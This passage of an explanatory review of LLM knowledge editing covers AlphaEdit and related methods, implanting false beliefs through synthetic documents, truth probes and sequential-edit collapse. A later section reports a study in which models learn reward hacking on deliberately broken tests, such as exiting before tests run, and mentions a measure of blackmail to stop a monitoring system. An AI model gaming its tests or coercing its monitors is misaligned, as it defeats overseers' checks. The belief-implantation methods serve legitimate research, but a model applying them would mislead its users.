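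Exact match has the opposite problem, since it fails acceptable variants of an answer, such as "J. R. Hind". A judge model can accept these variants, but Gu and colleagues warn that judges are slow and sensitive to their instructions. RLEdit scored lower with the judge than on exact match, perhaps because the judge was also instructed to fail answers that repeated or contradicted themselves.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

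All three scores depend on what the model writes after a question similar to the one in the edit. Gu and colleagues added a multiple-choice test in which the model sees its old answer and the new one and has to choose from memory. One version also offers "uncertain" as an option. They use the term *surface compliance* for cases where a model writes the new answer in free text but does not choose it in this test. In their example, an edited model writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, then picks "New Gods", its answer from before the edit.

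They repeated the test with a short passage in the prompt. Some passages supported the old answer, some the new one, and some a third answer that contradicted both. The table shows how often the model chose the new answer.

| Method | No passage | For the old answer | For the new answer | For a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% | 31.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 53.6% |
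| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% | 36.6% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% | 30.1% |

Gu and colleagues describe surface compliance as pervasive, but without a passage it mainly affects two of the three methods. AlphaEdit scores 79.4%, about the same as in free writing. RLEdit drops from 72.5% in free writing to 41.9%, and UltraEdit from 58.5% to 37.3%, close to the unedited model's score. Small differences in this test mean little, because the unedited model's average ranged from 38.4% to 51.3% when Gu and colleagues varied the wording, the order of the options and the "uncertain" option.

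RLEdit's result is striking because its edits had changed the model's probabilities a great deal. Gu and colleagues measured

Δ = log P(new answer | question) − log P(old answer | question)

and found an average of 8.17 for RLEdit. With natural logarithms, that makes the new answer typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. The model still chose the old answer or "uncertain" more often than not once both answers were in front of it. A large shift in probability after one form of question evidently need not carry over to another form.

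Even AlphaEdit's edits failed when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, and the edited model then chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did. The unedited model wrote these passages, and some are nonsense. The one for the asteroid 14 Irene describes it as a radioactive isotope and credits Aubert with the discovery. Passages supporting the new answer also raised the rate at which the unedited model chose it from 33.7% to 88.5%. This part of the test therefore measures how strongly the prompt influences a model's answers as well as how well an edit withstands contradiction.

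Facts are also harder to edit a second time. Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones, then restored the new answers. On the multiple-choice test, AlphaEdit scored 79.4% after the first round, 56.6% for the false answers in the second, and 56.8% after the third, which had the same targets as the first. UltraEdit nearly recovered its first score, but that score was barely above the unedited model's.

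### Testing for belief

A model edited with AlphaEdit passes a test of recognising the inserted fact as long as nothing in the prompt contradicts that fact. A person who really believed that cakes bake at 450°F would also set the oven to 450°F and defend the figure in an argument. Slocum and colleagues use a measure based on this idea, *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survives challenge, and whether the model's activations represent it as they represent true statements. "Belief" here refers only to these measurable properties, not to any experience the model may or may not have.

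They wrote 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility:

- Nine are *egregious* and contradict basic knowledge. The cake claim is one, and another is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.
- Five are *subtle*, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five are false accounts of events shortly before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. In one, Kansas voters approve a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, which they in fact rejected.
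- Five concern events after the cutoff, such as a claim that the United States abandoned its April 2025 tariffs before they took effect.

Each fact came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each fact's description into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents and an equal number of web texts.

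### Using the fact

In the first group of tests, Slocum and colleagues never asked for the fact directly. For the cake claim, these tests included the smart oven code, the bakery budget and a question about temperature-related safety rules in a commercial kitchen. They used a second model to judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and discarded ambiguous answers.

Prompting and synthetic documents both made the model use the false facts in these tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest. Results for events after the model's training cutoff are the weakest evidence of any method's effect, because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible.

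In one of the subtle facts, for example, a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents and the prompted model both built this effect into their code and cited Marconi. The AlphaEdit model proposed ordinary Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, and mentioned neither Marconi nor the supposed effect.

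In at least one case, the test of distant estimates detected whether the fact entered the model's reasoning, but not whether it changed the result. When asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate courses that combine psychology and finance, the prompted model answered about $23 million and the AlphaEdit model about $23.4 million. Only the prompted model gave the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand, so only its answer counted as using the fact.

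### Defending the fact

When challenged, a document-trained model is more likely than a prompted one to keep asserting the false fact. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model corrected itself and said that voters had defeated it, and the AlphaEdit model also gave the true result. Across all the facts, the warning only slightly lowered the document-trained models' agreement with the false version.

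The pattern was similar when the model had to find the error in a text stating the false fact, and when it debated Claude over four turns. In the Kansas debate, the document-trained model kept explaining away the objections, while the prompted model finally conceded that its story was "problematic".

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3 32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. Its position changed during the reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned, so a future model might do better.

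When the model appeared to have found the true account through a web search, its agreement with the false fact fell substantially, and much more than it did in response to argument. Slocum and colleagues also showed the original model search results supporting the false fact. For most classes, it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the trained model had moved towards the truth, as Gu and colleagues' results for the unedited model would lead one to expect. The trained model's shift need not mean that its belief was shallow, but it would be a practical problem for anyone relying on an implanted fact in a model with web access.

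### Looking inside the model

The third group of tests uses *truth probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements about ordinary subjects such as companies and plants, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts.

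Passing this test is not enough to show that a model believes a fact, because prompted models also pass it yet abandon the same facts under pressure. The probe may be detecting what the model would currently assert.

A stricter test is whether any direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each fact in turn, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed by recognising synthetic training. The probes could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but they missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

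Slocum and colleagues point out that even if a probe can detect inserted facts, this does not prove that the model disbelieves them. They broke one such probe down into interpretable features. Some features responded to false claims and hypothetical scenarios, as one would expect if the model doubted the facts, but others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may have partly learned the documents' style.

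### What training supplies and a targeted edit lacks

Document training retrains the model on about 20 million tokens of text for a single fact, so its success does not show that anyone can insert a belief with little training. But Slocum and colleagues' variations on the method help explain where AlphaEdit falls short.

The size of the weight change is probably not the main reason. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, implanted facts well when it was trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one. Such an adapter can still act at many layers, though, whereas AlphaEdit changed only one. Giving AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

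The variety of the training text mattered more. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks. A targeted edit resembles the paraphrases because it optimises for the fact in a few fixed forms, and nothing in the procedure trains the model to use the fact in other contexts.

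The documents do not seem to work by persuading the model. Replacing fictional institutions with real, respected ones made no difference. Labelling every document as false reduced belief only in the egregious facts, even though the model could easily recognise the warning when asked. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the facts were true did prevent implantation, and the model gave the true answers again when those instructions were absent. Slocum and colleagues think this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

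Their comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it takes each fact as a subject, a relation and a short object. A sentence about the margin of a vote on a constitutional amendment fits that form badly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test, with updates such as "The CEO of McDonald's is Robert Sterling". Sterling is fictional, so the model has no earlier associations with the name.

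The paper's own method teaches such a fact in three steps. First, a language model writes a background story explaining how the change came about. Then the target model lists related facts from its existing knowledge, such as the McDonald's slogan, and combines them with the new fact into questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that can be answered without the new fact.

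In the last step, called *context distillation*, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher answers with the story in its prompt. The student, which has a trainable LoRA adapter, usually sees only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimising

KL( P_teacher(answer | story, question) ‖ P_student(answer | question) )

where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The student can match the teacher only if the adapter supplies what the story would have told it.

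The table shows results for Qwen3 32B when it answered without reasoning in writing first. The second column of figures is portability.

| Method | Reworded question | Question that depends on the fact | Question needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Distillation on direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
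| Distillation on multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

AlphaEdit answered 96.5% of the original edit questions correctly, so a failure to store the fact does not explain its 4.3% on dependent questions. An awkward format does not explain it either. In the table, fine-tuning on plain questions about the new fact already reached 86.5%, so most of the gain over AlphaEdit came from ordinary training. This complicates Gao and colleagues' account, in which training on multi-step reasoning is crucial.

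Multi-step questions helped more where the task was harder. They raised the score from 62.5% to 71.9% on questions that combine several new facts, although this test probably had only about 32 questions, judging by the percentages. On counterfactual edits, many of them implausible, the method's portability was on average 90% higher than the best alternative's, compared with 10% higher on the realistic updates above.

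### Where implanted beliefs give way

Document training also works less well when the inserted fact is implausible. For each of their 24 facts, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model assigned to the false answer, and this accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Egregious facts needed more documents, and repeating a smaller set worked less well. When they cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, belief in one egregious claim about programming fell from 80% to 50%.

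Such beliefs are also inconsistent across tasks. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and false versions of a fact and asked which was more likely, the models tended not to choose the false version if it was egregious. The cake claim is one of these egregious facts, so its success in some demonstrations does not show that it would succeed in every test.

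Another weakness is that the training makes the model bring up the subject where it isn't relevant. One model, trained to believe that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials, mentioned it when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web text into the training data reduced this problem. Starting each document with a fixed tag, which the model was not trained to predict, also helped because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that tag.

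Some traces remain in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used five of the same false facts, including the one about cakes. Slocum and colleagues describe the effect in models trained without the added web text. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on unrelated web pages, which revealed the implanted subject. When they added this average back as a steering vector, the model wrote text resembling its training documents. Learning a fact in the ordinary way would presumably not shift a model's activations on every subject.

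### From stated belief to behaviour

Later experiments tested whether implanted beliefs change what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from 2026, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions, and it did not change their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did change behaviour on a practical task that measured gender bias.

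The smart oven example seems to conflict with this, but code for an oven needs a temperature, and the implanted fact supplies one. A meal plan doesn't have to mention factory farming unless the model also has a goal that makes it relevant. A fact can be available as an input without changing the model's goals, so the meal plan would be a failure to insert a tendency by means of facts.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) put implanted beliefs to a harder test by checking whether they would control what a model learns from later training. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Training a model to do this can cause emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. Telling the model in a prompt that the hacking is acceptable can prevent the spread, but the prompt has to be present during the training.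 Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could prevent the spread in advance.

Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The training worked by the standards of belief depth. The trained model expressed the belief far more often than the original model, kept it in debate, and rated its own reward hacking more favourably. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass these tests by cheating, for instance by ending the program before they ran.

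The documents did not protect the model. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs without the documents, and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them. Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, mostly on one measure, which tests whether a model will use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. With that measure excluded, learning to hack raised the score by 0.134 in models with the documents and by 0.033 in models without them. The prompt did prevent the spread in the original model.

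In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 synthetic documents stating that models which hack rewards also favour consequentialist ethics, the view that outcomes decide what is right. The original model did not associate the two, and learning to hack rewards barely changed its ethical reasoning. After training on the documents, learning to hack made the model markedly more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that shapes later learning, but at this scale cannot override a strong existing one.

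The content of the documents suggests another explanation. In the sample article that Jose and Stastny print, good systems find loopholes and tell people about them, but the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting them without telling anyone. A model that had absorbed the article might reasonably treat silent cheating as bad conduct. The model rated its own hacking favourably, which is evidence against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny agree that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better. They also used only one model, one set of problems and LoRA adapters, and they note that AI companies may train on far more such text.

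Their result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' findings about facts such as the Kansas vote. Slocum and colleagues tested how a belief affects a model's output while its weights stay fixed. A model can pass all of those tests even if the older association still determines what it learns in further training.

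## What repeated fact edits do to the rest of the model

A company that used editing to keep a chatbot up to date would have to change hundreds or thousands of facts in the same weights, one after another. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* describes two problems with this *sequential editing*. Later edits can erase earlier ones, and the weights can drift so far from their trained values that the model loses abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

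### More than a thousand edits in a row

Ren and colleagues compared eleven methods on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a reasoning model of similar size, and two models with 13 and 14 billion. They took edits from ZsRE (a set of questions and answers), a set of false statements about well-known subjects, and descriptions of events. The models wrote their answers unaided, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Its judgments matched people's on 96% of 250 answers.

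The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B after all the ZsRE edits, more than 1,000 in total. WISE keeps edits in a separate copy of some weights, GRACE keeps a table of corrected activations, and SCR retrieves the new facts as text.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
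| WISE | 2.84 | 2.46 | 10.30 | 2.35 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

AlphaEdit is the only method that changes the original weights and still works. Its locality score is 8.38, compared with 14.26 for the unedited model. The score evidently measures agreement with reference answers, since the unedited model would score 100 if it were compared with its own earlier answers. The model therefore got most of these answers wrong before any editing, and AlphaEdit lost about two fifths of the small number it got right.

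The results on false statements are clearer evidence of damage, because the unedited model scores 30.19 for locality on them and the model edited with AlphaEdit scores 1.33. Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to unrelated questions kept their exact wording after editing. With AlphaEdit, 20.68% of the answers were identical after a single edit and 1.31% after the full sequence, although this test also counts harmless rewording as a change.

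The methods fail after different numbers of edits. ROME's reliability on Llama 3.1 fell from 80% after one edit to 43% after twenty and 2% after fifty. MEMIT still scored 71% after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. It had earlier succeeded with 10,000 facts in GPT-J, but there it inserted all the facts in one batch, so its formula could fit them together. Larger models did not help. ROME's reliability on Qwen3 14B fell from 68.49% for single edits to 0.08% after the sequence of edits. AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on the model. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it scored close to zero after sequential editing with both settings that Ren and colleagues tried for its penalty on large changes.

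### Reasoning models and events

Ren and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before it answers. AlphaEdit's reliability was 46%. The scores are whole numbers, so this was probably after only 100 edits.

Some failures happened during reasoning. One edit named Dagobert, a Frankish king, as the father of Eteocles, who is a son of Oedipus in Greek myth. The model began with Dagobert, doubted it, reasoned that Eteocles must have been a Frank, and settled on another Frankish king, Clovis I. Ren and colleagues attribute such cases to outdated knowledge returning, but Clovis is neither the old answer nor the new one. The edit seems to have introduced associations with Dagobert without establishing the fact. The document-trained reasoning model that Slocum and colleagues tested was much steadier.

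The editing methods differ greatly in how they affect mathematics. Before editing, the reasoning model averaged 53.47% on five sets of competition-style problems. ROME reduced this to 50.73% after ten edits and to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, the model scored 53.92% after ten edits and 53.12% after 100. Ren and colleagues conclude that editing the weights consistently damages a model's core abilities, but their results show no such damage to mathematics from 100 AlphaEdit edits.

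Events are harder because they contain several linked facts. To edit them into the weights, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o split each description into facts with a subject, a relation and an object. After the full sequence of events, AlphaEdit had raised Llama 3.1's score on questions about them from 7.08% to 14.22% but lowered its locality score from 56.73% to 19.96%. Retrieval scored 53.04% on the questions and 50.90% on locality.

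The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, which received the original text. In an example from the instructions to GPT-4o, Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its chief executive. The sample answer lists the founding and the appointment but omits Bergen, so an editor given only those two facts could not teach the model where the company was founded.

### Why a small change might spread

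Ren and colleagues propose that the damage comes from directions in the activations that normally carry very little signal. They record a layer's activations on *n* texts, subtract the average, and find the main directions in which the activations vary. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the signal along it is σ/√*n*. If an edit shifts the activations by *c* along that direction, the relative change is

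R = √*n* · |*c*| / σ

Suppose *n* = 100, and an edit causes a shift of 0.1 along each of two directions. In a strong direction with σ = 50, the typical signal is 5 and R = 0.02. In a weak direction with σ = 0.5, the typical signal is 0.05 and R = 2, so the shift is twice as large as the signal. Ten such edits that all pushed the same way would raise R to 0.2 in the strong direction and 20 in the weak one.

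The account rests on three assumptions, and Ren and colleagues call the whole framework "a falsifiable hypothesis":

- The activations really do have many very weak directions.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The main directions stay roughly the same over a short run of edits.

Good evidence supports the existence of weak directions. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was about 194 and the smallest about 0.0000034. The strongest directions change little over the first few edits, but the weak ones, which matter most to the theory, can rotate almost completely after a single edit. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

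The link between R and behaviour is weaker. After one edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, R exceeded 1 in about 99.9% of directions in most of the measured layers. But a model with one such edit still gives the new answer about 80% of the time, and the reasoning model kept its mathematical ability through 100 AlphaEdit edits. So an R above 1 does not by itself mean serious harm.

The measurements also need checking. In Llama 3.1, the average change in the activations was 1.79 at layer 10 and 9.00 at layer 30 for all three methods. Three different weight changes are unlikely to change the activations by the same average amount, so part of the measured change may come from something else the runs shared.

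Ren and colleagues also report that reliability falls as R rises, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But R and the loss of reliability both grow with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

### Edits that succeed in a broken model

A developer who checks only the edited facts may not notice that the rest of the model has failed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 consecutive edits to Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In three of five pairings of model and method, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell to about the 25% expected from guessing: 27.5% for AlphaEdit on Qwen, 24.25% for MEMIT on Mistral, and 21.25% for a LoRA adapter with aggressive training settings on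 Mistral. In all three, edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. Since one of the failures involved an adapter, the problem is not limited to methods that calculate a weight change from a formula.

Qwen kept most of its performance after editing with MEMIT, scoring 60.5% compared with 62.75% before, so it is hard to predict which pairing of method and model will fail. Anand used the published settings, but with 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to estimate the statistics that protect old facts. This may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit somewhat less stable.

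*Moir* (2026) explains why locality can miss such a collapse. The usual test draws its unrelated facts from the same source as the edits, so it checks only other short factual statements. The paper cites a study in which editing reduced the share of syntactically valid programs that code models produced by up to 86 percentage points.

Anand's main finding concerns a subtler kind of damage. When a model reads a document that contradicts what it remembers, it has to decide which to trust. Anand measured this on facts that no edit had touched, by calculating

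M = log P(document's alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

for the same question and passage before and after editing. Some passages gave the alternative as a genuine update and others as a false claim. A value far from zero means a confident decision, and a developer could let the model answer only when it is confident. This works only if confident decisions are usually right.

To test that, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and averaged the error rate over every cut-off. After 1,000 edits with a gently trained adapter, Qwen's MMLU score was still 62.75%, but this average error had risen by 0.107. Random weight changes of the same size raised it by 0.005. The edits also raised the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions from 21.7% to 34.2%.

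The gentle adapter, which Anand treats as the cleanest case, made Qwen much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96. Random changes that raised perplexity by a similar amount increased the average error by 0.088, which is most of the adapter's increase of 0.107, although they also ruined the MMLU score. MEMIT is better evidence for an effect separate from worse text prediction, because it increased the average error by 0.102 while raising perplexity only to 11.49.

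The damage also appeared in a complete retrieval system. Anand gave Qwen a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% without edits to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after the gentle adapter. This is a stress test, since real searches would rarely return such a difficult set every time. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on Mistral the same 1,000 edits raised average error by 0.047 to 0.149, depending only on their order.

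### Protecting the strongest directions in the weights

AlphaEdit was supposed to prevent this kind of collapse, but its protection of old facts is only approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the small disturbances it lets through build up over a sequence of edits. In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, proposed protecting directions found in the weights themselves. Their method, REVIVE, starts by splitting a weight matrix into simple parts:

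W = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

A feed-forward matrix can be split into parts, each of which responds to one input direction *v* and writes one output direction *u*, with strength σ. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest parts of Llama 3's feed-forward matrices, which together held 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 62.6% of its performance on general language tests. They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Changes to the strongest directions did the most harm, and changes to the weakest did little.

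This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' emphasis on weak directions, but they measured relative changes in activations, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured directions in the weights. Zhang and colleagues' account has more direct support because only they changed chosen directions and measured the effect on performance.

REVIVE takes the weight change from any editing method and removes every component that reads from or writes to a strong direction:

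ΔW_safe = sum of (*u*ᵢᵀΔW*v*ⱼ) *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ over *i* > *k* and *j* > *k*

Here *k* is the number of strong directions to protect. Zhang and colleagues choose *k* so that these directions hold 10% of the total strength. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have strengths 10 and 1 along its two axes, and a proposed edit might add 0.2 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.4 and 0.5 in the second. If *k* = 1, only the 0.5 remains, because each of the other numbers involves the strong direction as an input or an output.

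The REVIVE filter prevented collapse over long sequences of edits. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer 0.08% of the time with MEMIT alone and 83.45% of the time with REVIVE added. On general language tests, AlphaEdit without REVIVE collapsed after about 8,000 CounterFact edits, while models with REVIVE kept an average of 86.34% of their original performance after 10,000. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J, the hypernetwork MEND scored 0% on ZsRE without REVIVE and 81.2% with it. REVIVE added about 2% to MEMIT's editing time on Llama 3.

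REVIVE may help partly by keeping changes to the weights small. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the size of one GPT-J weight matrix grew from about 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. The direction of the changes seems to matter too, because PRUNE, a rival method that limits their size without removing particular directions, did much worse than REVIVE.

Zhang and colleagues also tested REVIVE on 20,000 CounterFact edits. Combined with AlphaEdit, it scored 97.50% on the edited prompts and 87.24% on rewordings. But these scores only require the model to assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so guessing would score 50%. On neighbouring subjects, the four methods tested with REVIVE scored between 57% and 62%, closer to guessing than to the unedited model's 89.73%.

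Protecting more directions better preserves facts about neighbouring subjects but weakens the edits. In a test with 10,000 MEMIT edits, raising the share of protected directions from 5% to 30% increased the score on neighbouring subjects from 59.70% to 71.86% but lowered the score on reworded prompts from 86.03% to 67.56%.

The 20,000-edit test did not include general language tests or questions that depend on an edited fact. It also cannot detect surface compliance, where a model writes the new answer but does not choose it over the old one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use newer tests of whether an edit really succeeds. Their results show that a model can survive a very long sequence of edits, but they do not show that it can use the added facts.

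### Supplying the fact as text

Retrieval avoids damaging the weights by adding the stored facts that best match each question to the prompt. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, it scored 46.41% for portability, compared with 8.58% for AlphaEdit. However, an irrelevant fact in the prompt can alter an answer. With the full set of facts in the store, only 45.96% of answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same.

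Retrieval can work less well on an edited model than on an unedited one. With all the ZsRE edits, retrieval alone scored 46.4% on portability, while retrieval with AlphaEdit scored 26.8%. This fits Anand's finding that editing makes a model worse at using documents.

Retrieval adds time mainly when the model answers questions. Ren and colleagues measured about 1.75 seconds per question for retrieval from 1,000 stored facts, compared with 0.83 seconds for the edited model. However, AlphaEdit needed 14.07 seconds to make each edit, while storing a fact took almost no time. At these rates, retrieval takes less time overall until users have asked roughly 15 questions per stored fact.

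Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested a much larger stream of real updates. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes to the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates, and within 10,000 updates WISE's accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. They did not test AlphaEdit, and their study came before REVIVE.

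Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions, but the store contained those same questions with their answers. It scored 78.64% on rewordings and 66.16% on questions written in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Accuracy on older updates declined as the store filled with similar entries. Storing all the updates at most doubled the time per question.

Retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two updates. For instance, in one update the podcast is named after the iPod, and in another Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the thing the podcast is named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on similar wording may miss the second fact. The system found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Many of Ren and colleagues' portability questions probably name the edited subject or depend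 on one new fact, which would explain why retrieval did better on them.

For developers who cannot accept slower answers, Thede and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter beat the specialised editors they tested. The adapter worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then gradually forgot earlier ones. Blending its weights from before and after each batch of updates largely prevented this forgetting. The blended adapter learned more slowly at first but kept learning new facts throughout the stream, and later training sometimes improved its recall of earlier updates.

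## Adding a skill as a difference between two sets of weights

Besides preserving older facts in an adapter, arithmetic on weights can move a skill from a donor model to a target model.

### Task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 as *task arithmetic*. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the task vector is

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

and adding it to a target model gives

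θ(new) = θ(target) + λτ

where λ sets the strength. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changes them from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.4). Then τ = (0.2, −0.1). If the target's weights are (0.9, 0.7), adding τ with λ = 1 changes them to (1.1, 0.6). A negative λ makes a model worse at the task, and adding several task vectors can improve it at several tasks. A real task vector has a number for every weight that the training changed, so it can be over a million times as large as a steering vector.

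The addition works position by position, so the weight in each position has to do the same job in both models. Suppose a feed-forward block has a detector for dates in position 1 and a detector for prices in position 2. Swapping the two, along with the vectors they write, leaves the block's output unchanged. But a task vector that improves the date detector in the original block would alter the price detector in the swapped one. Two models trained separately could differ in this way throughout. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid the problem because they start with the same detectors in the same positions. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces the restriction to the method's use of coordinates, and a target model with a different starting point needs another approach.

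A common ancestor may not be enough if the models have since moved far apart. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved fine-tuning changes between versions of a model, and this worked best when the versions were *linearly connected*. That means a model's error *L* stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

*L*(*t*θ_A + (1 − *t*)θ_B) ≤ max(*L*(θ_A), *L*(θ_B)) + ε, for every *t* from 0 to 1

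where ε is small. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied models that link images and text, and identified a different property as the crucial one. They call it *weight disentanglement*: each task vector changes the model's output on inputs from its own task and leaves its output on other inputs alone.

### Reasoning vectors

Training on maths problems changes more than a model's reasoning, since the model also picks up the content and format of the examples. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to remove these by subtracting a second trained model instead of the base. They took two public Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. One had learned by imitating worked solutions, which is supervised fine-tuning. The other had learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which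 the model attempts each problem several times and the training makes its better attempts more likely. The reasoning vector is

*v* = θ(GRPO) − θ(supervised)

Zbeeb and colleagues added *v*, with λ = 1, to the official chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Prompt" means they also told the model to think step by step.

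| Test | 1.5B unchanged | Vector | Vector and prompt | 7B unchanged | Vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
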